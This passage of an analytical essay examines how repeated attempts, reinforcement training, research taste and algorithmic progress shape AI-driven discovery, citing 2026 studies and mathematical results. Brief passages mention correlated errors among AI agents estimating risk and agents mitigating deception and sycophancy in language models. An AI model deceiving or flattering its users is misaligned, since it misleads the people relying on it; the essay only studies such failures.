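The formula also assumes that the tries fail independently. Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of its tries, averaged over 100 problems. If its chance is 1% on every problem, 500 tries at each will solve about 99 of them. If its chance is 2% on half the problems and zero on the rest, 500 tries will solve 50, and so will 5,000. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to predict how much extra tries will help.

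A solver also needs a way to recognise a success. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in a thousand, and the solver is right once in a million tries. The checker will then accept about 1,000 wrong answers for each right one, so the first answer to pass has about a 0.1% chance of being right. Running the solver for longer doesn't improve this. A checker therefore has to accept wrong answers less often than the solver produces right ones, which is hard when right ones are very rare. Voting worked on the Tower of Hanoi because the model was nearly always right about a single move, but it would discard a right answer that turns up once in a million tries.

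*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a case with neither independent attempts nor a checker. Developers may want AI agents to research whether the next generation of AI is safe and combine the results into one estimate of the risk. Because the agents share weights, training and data, their errors are likely to be correlated, according to the paper, and people would have trouble spotting those errors because the work is hard to supervise. Agreement among a thousand agents could then make a wrong estimate look well supported, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. Groups of human researchers share biases too, but copies of one model are an extreme case.

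### Repeated tries by language models

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models try the same problems many times and counted the problems that at least one try solved. One benchmark was SWE-bench Lite, in which a model has to fix real reported bugs so that the program passes the project's own tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one try and 56% with 250, overtaking the best system of the time, which fixed 43% with one try.

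The model's chance of fixing many of the bugs must have been close to zero, because 44% remained unfixed after 250 tries. With a 15.9% chance on every bug, it would have fixed practically all of them. Brown and colleagues found that the share of solved problems often grew with the logarithm of the number of tries. Going from 1 try to 250 takes about eight doublings, and each doubling added about five percentage points here. At that rate, fixing the remaining bugs would take about 100,000 tries per bug, and the rate might not hold.

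Developers can also raise p through training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, a checker marks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the text that led to right answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models trained this way with their base models, the same networks before this training, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models solved more problems with many attempts.

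An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average with 1 try | Average with 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. They concluded that this kind of training doesn't give a model new abilities, but that training it on a stronger model's solutions can.

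Making more attempts also raises the chance of a lucky guess. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including it. A checker that tests only the final answer would count this as a solution, so some of the base models' lead could come from lucky guesses, at least on problems with short answers.

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) traces the loss of solutions to the first step. It uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 4 and 8 make 24 as (8 − 2) × 4 or (4 + 8) × 2. Training changed the probabilities of openings 11 to 16 times as much as those of later steps. The trained models could still finish solutions that they now rarely started, so training had narrowed their choice of what to execute but left execution intact. Changing how they chose an opening restored up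 to 38% of solution coverage without lowering single-attempt accuracy, though prompting them differently did not work. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly found that such training changed the answers a model gave, but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the conclusion that training adds nothing new. It tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 tries. A "non-trivial fraction" became solvable during training, including on a benchmark not used in training. As training continued, the model also lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly hid the gains in the total score. When researchers trained only on the hardest problems, which the model had solved in none of eight tries, its score with 256 tries rose above the base model's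 on difficult benchmarks.

Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model had no chance of solving a problem. If each try has a 1 in 500 chance of success, all 256 will fail about 60% of the time. Some of the new solutions may therefore have been rare before training rather than impossible. That distinction matters less than the dispute suggests, because a model whose chance rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred has, for practical purposes, become able to solve the problem.

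*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts help most on problems that a model solves only occasionally. Training that removes those occasional successes makes the model worse at search, even if its first answers improve. The paper recommends treating three jobs separately: discovering new solutions, protecting rare ones and strengthening reliable ones.

These experiments partly support both sides of the argument about minds. A base model and its trained version have the same size and run at the same speed, yet the trained one needs far fewer tries on many problems because its guesses are better guided. A defender of the universality argument can fairly answer that the base model catches up if it keeps trying. But it catches up only because the problems have checkers and its chance of solving them was never very small. For an idea like the one that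 refuted ETH, nobody knows what chance an earlier model would have had.

### When each try is expensive

A failed attempt to fix a bug uses a little computing time. In AI research, an attempt may be a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 large experiments a year, and one idea in a thousand is a breakthrough. If it picks ideas at random, it has a 9.5% chance of finding at least one breakthrough in a year. If its researchers can pick ideas that each have a one in a hundred chance of being a breakthrough, the chance rises to 63%. A laboratory picking at random would have to run 1,000 experiments to do as well.

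The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and later surpass the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. It treats coding and research taste separately. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a laboratory can run, and research taste determines how much it gains from each. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile of taste gains 3.7 times as much from the same experiments as the median researcher.

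Coding speed and computing power can replace each other only to a limited extent. If L is coding labour and C is computing power, both relative to today and after adjusting for diminishing returns, the number of experiments is proportional to

(a × C^(−0.155) + (1 − a) × L^(−0.155))^(−1/0.155),

where a is the weight on computing power. Setting a to one half, to keep the arithmetic simple, gives these results for a fixed amount of computing power:

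| Coding speed | Number of experiments |
|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.9 times today's |
| 100 times | 6.7 times |
| 1,000 times | 13 times |
| Unlimited | 87 times |

With these weights, coding would have to become about 19 times faster to gain as much as raising taste from 1 to 3.7. Achieving that speedup by hiring would take more than 350 times as many programmers, because the model assumes that coding speed grows only as the square root of the number of programmers working in parallel.

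The 3.7 is an estimate, because nobody can give two researchers the same career and compare what they discover. The model also averages taste over the whole staff, which understates the best researchers' effect if they choose what everyone else works on. In the model, AI systems' taste improves as their developers use more computing power and better training methods.

### Tests of research taste

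Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's choices with those of the company's researchers. It selects 129 moments when a researcher took a detour, all from sessions between January and March 2026 on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Several Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

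These figures come only from moments where the researcher could have done better, so they don't show that Claude had better judgement than the researchers. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model that won 64% of the first set and 20% of the second would win 42% of an even mix. The judge also had to predict where Claude's suggestion would have led, since nobody tried it. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of progress, since both models were tested on the same moments.

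A benchmark can also test how well models judge which research proposals are worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The discussion was useful because the researchers often disagreed and had sometimes misread a proposal. Agreement was 53% before the discussion, and 68% among judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about afterwards. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

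The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. In the full paper, Baig and colleagues report scores as low as about 41% for other models. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general agent benchmarks, so their skill at agent tasks doesn't seem to have carried over to judging proposals.

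Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, but only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question pay too much attention to how well each one fits the question, even though a proposal that fits perfectly may not be worth pursuing.

It is less clear that the researchers were right. The benchmark measures agreement with their opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were useful. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and said that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. *TastyBench* doesn't rely on opinions and instead asks models which papers will gain citations fastest. Models did badly at this too, but its developers suspect that citations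 are a poor measure of a paper's value.

AI systems do much better when they can test their ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents proposed training methods and data, and benchmarks measured the results. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. The agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents hadn't seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

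The agents reached their result through repeated testing, which shows that an AI system can do without excellent taste when tests are cheap and the goal is measurable. The comparison doesn't show that their first guesses were better than the researchers'. In an earlier project, Anthropic asked whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in a week, while Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. A score on a small model imperfectly predicts what will work on a large one, and a search that tries many methods will find some that score well on the small model but fail on the large one.

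### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

Some researchers think discovery depends more on experiments, data and computing power than on ideas. Several AI researchers interviewed in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected that the time needed to run experiments would limit progress even if AI supplied unlimited thinking. But they expected AI to learn more from the same computing power by designing better experiments, catching subtle bugs, stopping unpromising runs early and testing ideas on a smaller scale. They guessed that AI progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were.

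This objection is stronger against speed than against better guesses. If experiments are scarce, a mind that only thinks faster spends most of its time waiting for results. Choosing experiments better reduces how many it needs to run.

Anthropic, by contrast, argues that insights like the one behind the transformer come years apart, and that most progress consists of making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal without ever acquiring good taste. This is a plausible account of recent AI research, but in that research people chose the experiments using human taste. Better choices might have led to the next such insight sooner, and we can't tell from the record how much sooner.

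Anthropic also cites Amdahl's law, under which the slowest part of a process limits how much faster the whole can get. If a researcher spends half their time coding and AI makes coding eight times faster, the whole job takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 as long, so the researcher is only 1.8 times as productive. Even instant coding would at most double the pace. The company's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but it says this overstates the real gain, and reviewing the code has become a bottleneck.

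Google's experience fits this pattern. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's October safety report for the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) adds that AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

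In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International connects this with a faster release schedule, with four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu and the report could both be right. AI may contribute a lot to each new model without speeding up progress, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. The report is better evidence about the overall pace because it set out to assess it, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general impression and has an interest in making the laboratory's progress sound impressive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was also planning to spend nearly $205 billion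 on infrastructure that year, so more computing power could explain much of the improvement.

Good choices can also reduce the number of experiments only so far. Suppose 1,000 explanations are equally likely and each experiment has a yes-or-no result. Testing one explanation at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. If each experiment can be designed to rule out half of the remaining explanations, ten are enough. Even a more intelligent experimenter cannot reliably find the right explanation with fewer than ten, unless it already has a reason to think some explanations are more likely than others.

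This limit hardly matters in mathematics, because a solver can test a proof by thinking or computing. It matters much more in medicine. Anthropic gives the example of a drug's effects over decades of use, which no amount of intelligence can observe sooner. A mind that understood the body much better might predict those effects correctly on the first day, and it could save many patients by choosing a better drug to test. But doctors would still have to wait for the results or find some other reason to trust the prediction.

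## Whether others can take over a method once it is found

Anyone who multiplies very long numbers in Python runs Karatsuba's method, usually without having heard of him. If discovery is hard and execution is easy, an advantage in discovery should last only until others learn the result. A superior mind might find every new method first, but people could soon run the same programs, just as fast on the same computers. This helps defenders of the universality argument, because people wouldn't need to be good at discovery. Published algorithms already spread this way, and Stack Overflow (2021) describes them as an "algorithmic commons" that helps all programmers write better software.

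Others can use a method with only its instructions. To check it, they need a proof or enough tests to be confident that it works. To extend it to new problems, they need to understand why it works, which may take years more even for someone who can already use and check it.

### Simpler proofs within days

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced the refutation of ETH, which had taken 27 years to find. By 28 October, Fortnow had reported on Computational Complexity that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Both proofs use a slower algorithm to make the argument easier to follow, and Fortnow advised readers to start with O'Donnell's.

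O'Donnell's paper also mentions that Bernardo Subercaseaux had already extended the result to machines that can guess, which find a solution if any sequence of guesses leads to one. An ordinary computer can imitate T steps of such a machine by trying every sequence of guesses, which takes time exponential in T. Subercaseaux pointed out that the new algorithm makes the exponent grow more slowly than T.

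This is good evidence that an advantage in discovery can be short-lived. But this algorithm was relatively easy for others to take over, because it combined mostly old techniques that specialists already understood, and they only had to learn how the parts fitted together.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether top players could learn from it.

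They searched the network's internal activity for patterns associated with particular plans. They kept only patterns that contained information missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. They then picked chess positions to illustrate each of these concepts.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. They first chose moves in a set of positions, then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally chose moves in new positions that involved the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

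| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages come from only 12 positions per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. Together, the players got 13 out of 52 right before studying and 24 out of 52 afterwards. Luck alone would rarely produce such a rise, but the second set may have been easier, and no control group tried both sets without the lesson.

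In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to that square. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around the opponent's king, so in one line of play White could later give up the queen and still have the better game. The grandmaster saw the point once the calculations were available. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

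Another concept, valuing space on the board over winning material, did not transfer to the player who studied it. The player had found AlphaZero's move in one position before studying the concept, but rejected its move in a later position. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final test but chose another. These players had learned the idea but not when to trust it.

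The experiment supports Deutsch's view that people can understand ideas they didn't create, even when a very different kind of mind found them. But Schut and colleagues chose concepts that looked teachable, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Even after the lesson, some of the best players in the world disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half the positions.

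### Checking every step without understanding

Fortnow's *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives an example of the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. As a new graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad until he felt he had checked every step. His adviser, Michael Sipser, then asked for the intuition instead of the details. "I had nothing", Fortnow writes. He only really understood the result years later, after he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

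He told this story because of complaints about OpenAI's October release, which contained more than 700 manuscripts. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, criticised the company for splitting 372 results across so many files and for failing to credit ideas properly. She argued that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps are new and which are well known. She wrote that the ideas will not become common knowledge among mathematicians until they are explained well enough.

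Fortnow replied that people had generally not written crystal-clear proofs either, especially in early versions. He could not follow some famous human proofs and decided to trust others who had read them. He also expects simpler versions of the important AI results to follow, and points out that readers can now ask an AI system for help when they get stuck. Both of them can be right, because a badly written proof is slow to understand whether a person or an AI wrote it, but hundreds of them at once create far more work for readers than one from Håstad did.

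### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note and released the proof itself only as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months to finish.

Checking the proof took about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs confirmed that the proof was valid. Two more programs found that the proved theorem matched a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Mathematicians can therefore use the result immediately. For a century they have proved theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop that condition without reading any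 of Alpöge's code.

Hardly anyone can extend the proof yet. The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human being could reasonably claim to understand it. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) expects the code to contain new connections between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Scott Aaronson thinks it will take years to distil the ideas.

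The length of the code overstates the difficulty. Anthropic reports that Claude needed 13 million lines of Lean to write out the proof of Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians had understood for decades. A Lean proof has to include every trivial step, and it starts from the small part of mathematics that people had already formalised. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted most of the argument in his proof was probably unnecessary, and that he had been joking when he said a written version ran to over 250,000 pages. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, which would still take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day.

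People can make such proofs readable with effort. In September, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking AI-generated arguments about fluids into an acceptable form. Buckmaster then explained some of the key ideas to him over the phone. By November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had a readable proof of a stronger result, that an ideal fluid can blow up without any outside force.

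A readable version can also contain mistakes that the formal proof doesn't have. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem is still proved, but someone who learned the argument from the written version could not rely on the Lean check to show that this argument is correct.

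Mathematicians may also have less reason to look for a better explanation once they can look up the answer. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. Weather forecasters already have good methods for calculating how fluids move, so the problem was valuable mainly for the mathematics that people might develop while solving it.

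### Secrets and the next discovery

Others can't take over a method that its discoverer keeps secret. Anthropic and OpenAI each had an algorithm that refuted ETH more than a week before the public heard about it. Secrecy would not have protected either company's lead for long, since the other already had a similar result. Announcing a result without the method can still help others reach it, as when public models proved that non-sofic groups exist after OpenAI said that its own model had done so.

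Mathematicians usually have to publish a theorem to get credit for it, whereas someone with a better way to train AI systems or trade shares can profit from it for years without telling anyone. The speed with which mathematical results spread is therefore weak evidence of how quickly methods spread when they are worth more if rivals don't have them.

Publishing a method also doesn't give others the system that found it. OpenAI's October results and both refutations of ETH came from models the companies had not released. If such a system keeps making discoveries, it can stay ahead even when others copy every one.

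Suppose a laboratory finds r new methods a year and publishes them all, and other people need L years to learn each one. At any time, the laboratory has

r × L

methods that the others are still learning. With ten discoveries a year and a delay of six months, it is always five methods ahead. If each method makes the same work 20% faster, the laboratory works 1.2⁵ times as fast as everyone else, or about two and a half times. The others are never more than six months behind, but they never catch up unless the discoveries slow down or they learn faster.

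This assumes that people can learn any number of methods at once. If they can learn only eight a year, the gap widens by two methods every year. OpenAI released 372 results in a day. If one specialist needs a month to understand each result, understanding them all would take 31 years of work. A few hundred specialists could finish in weeks if enough of them knew the right fields and were free to do the work.

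### When a better method beats a faster computer

The advantage of having better methods depends on how good those methods are, and faster computers can sometimes make up for a worse method. Suppose an old method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem with n items and a new one takes n³. On equal computers, the new method is faster for ten or more items. If someone using the old method buys a computer a million times faster, the new method is still faster for 36 or more items.

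The result is very different if the old method takes n² steps and the new one takes 1,000 × n. On equal computers, the new method is faster above 1,000 items. If the old method runs on a computer a million times faster, the new one wins only above a billion items. The algorithms that refuted ETH beat older methods only on inputs larger than anyone will ever use.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) measured how often algorithms had improved faster than hardware. They collected 113 families of algorithms, each containing all the exact methods for one problem, from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. For 110 of these families, they compared the average yearly reduction in the number of steps with the yearly improvement in computer chips.

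| Size of problem (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Better algorithms save more time on larger problems. Replacing a method that takes n steps with one that takes log₂ n steps makes a problem with 16 items four times faster to solve, and one with a million items about 50,000 times faster.

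Algorithm families varied widely around these averages. Just under half hardly improved, perhaps because people neglected them or because their first methods were already the best possible. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because someone replaced an exponential-time method with a much faster one. Hardware improved steadily, while a typical family had only one or two improvements in its history. A better algorithm might therefore take decades to arrive, then immediately provide a larger speedup than hardware had over those decades.

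Sherry and Thompson mostly ignored constant factors, such as the 1,000 in 1,000 × n. In the families where they could count the steps, about 65% of the total, they found that newer algorithms did not generally have larger constants. The fastest methods for multiplying matrices are an exception, and their constants are so large that nobody seems to use these methods. The families they couldn't check may include more such cases.

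In an earlier study, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found a smaller role for algorithms, estimating that they had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware, mostly through small improvements. The two results are hard to compare because Grace studied performance on practical tasks, whereas Sherry and Thompson counted worst-case steps. Both also describe a time when people made nearly all the discoveries, and the pace may be different now.

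A faster computer speeds up every program, but a new algorithm helps with only one problem or a few. However, copying an algorithm costs almost nothing, while each new user of a faster computer has to buy one. A lead in hardware can therefore outlast a lead in published methods.

### Ideas that are worth more on large computers

In AI training, someone who copies a better method may still get much less from it than the discoverer does. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas were responsible.

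In one study, researchers removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computing. All of them together, including the transformer itself, cut the computing needed by a factor of only about 8 at this scale.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of neural network, at several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with the amount of computing.

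By 2023, the computing used to train a typical notable model had reached about 1.3 × 10²² calculations, though the largest models used far more. Extending the trend to that level gives the following estimates:

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 times |
| Dividing the computing better between a larger network and more text | 3.7 times |
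| Improvements that help equally at any scale | 2.6 times |
| All of these together | about 3,360 times |

The first two gains depend on scale. Multiplied together, they give a gain of about 1,300 times, which is 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of 10¹⁶ calculations, which is tiny by today's standards, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at only about 20 times. Hardware improved about 32 times in a decade, so on small computers it may have mattered more than all the new methods.

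The 2023 figures are uncertain. None of the networks in these experiments had more than 29 million parameters, so the figures depend on the trend holding at much larger scales. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTM's results. The estimates still fall short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which better training data and smaller improvements might explain. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is safer than any particular number, because it appeared within the range of the experiments.

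Even the estimate of 22,000 doesn't show that ideas were the main cause of progress, because the raw computing used in training grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same decade. But the effects of ideas and computing are hard to separate, since the same computing would have produced much less progress if it had been used to train LSTMs.

Once a method is published, others can use it, but how much they benefit can depend on their computing power. Anyone can read how a transformer works, and a student can train a small one on a laptop, but a company with a thousand times as much computing power benefits more from the same idea.

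The need for large computers also affects who makes the next discovery. An idea that helps only at large scale may look mediocre or even harmful in a small experiment, so a researcher with little computing power could have the idea and reject it. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a similar explanation on Overcoming Bias for why algorithms and hardware have often improved at similar rates. In his account, there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but people can't explore most of them until computers are fast enough.
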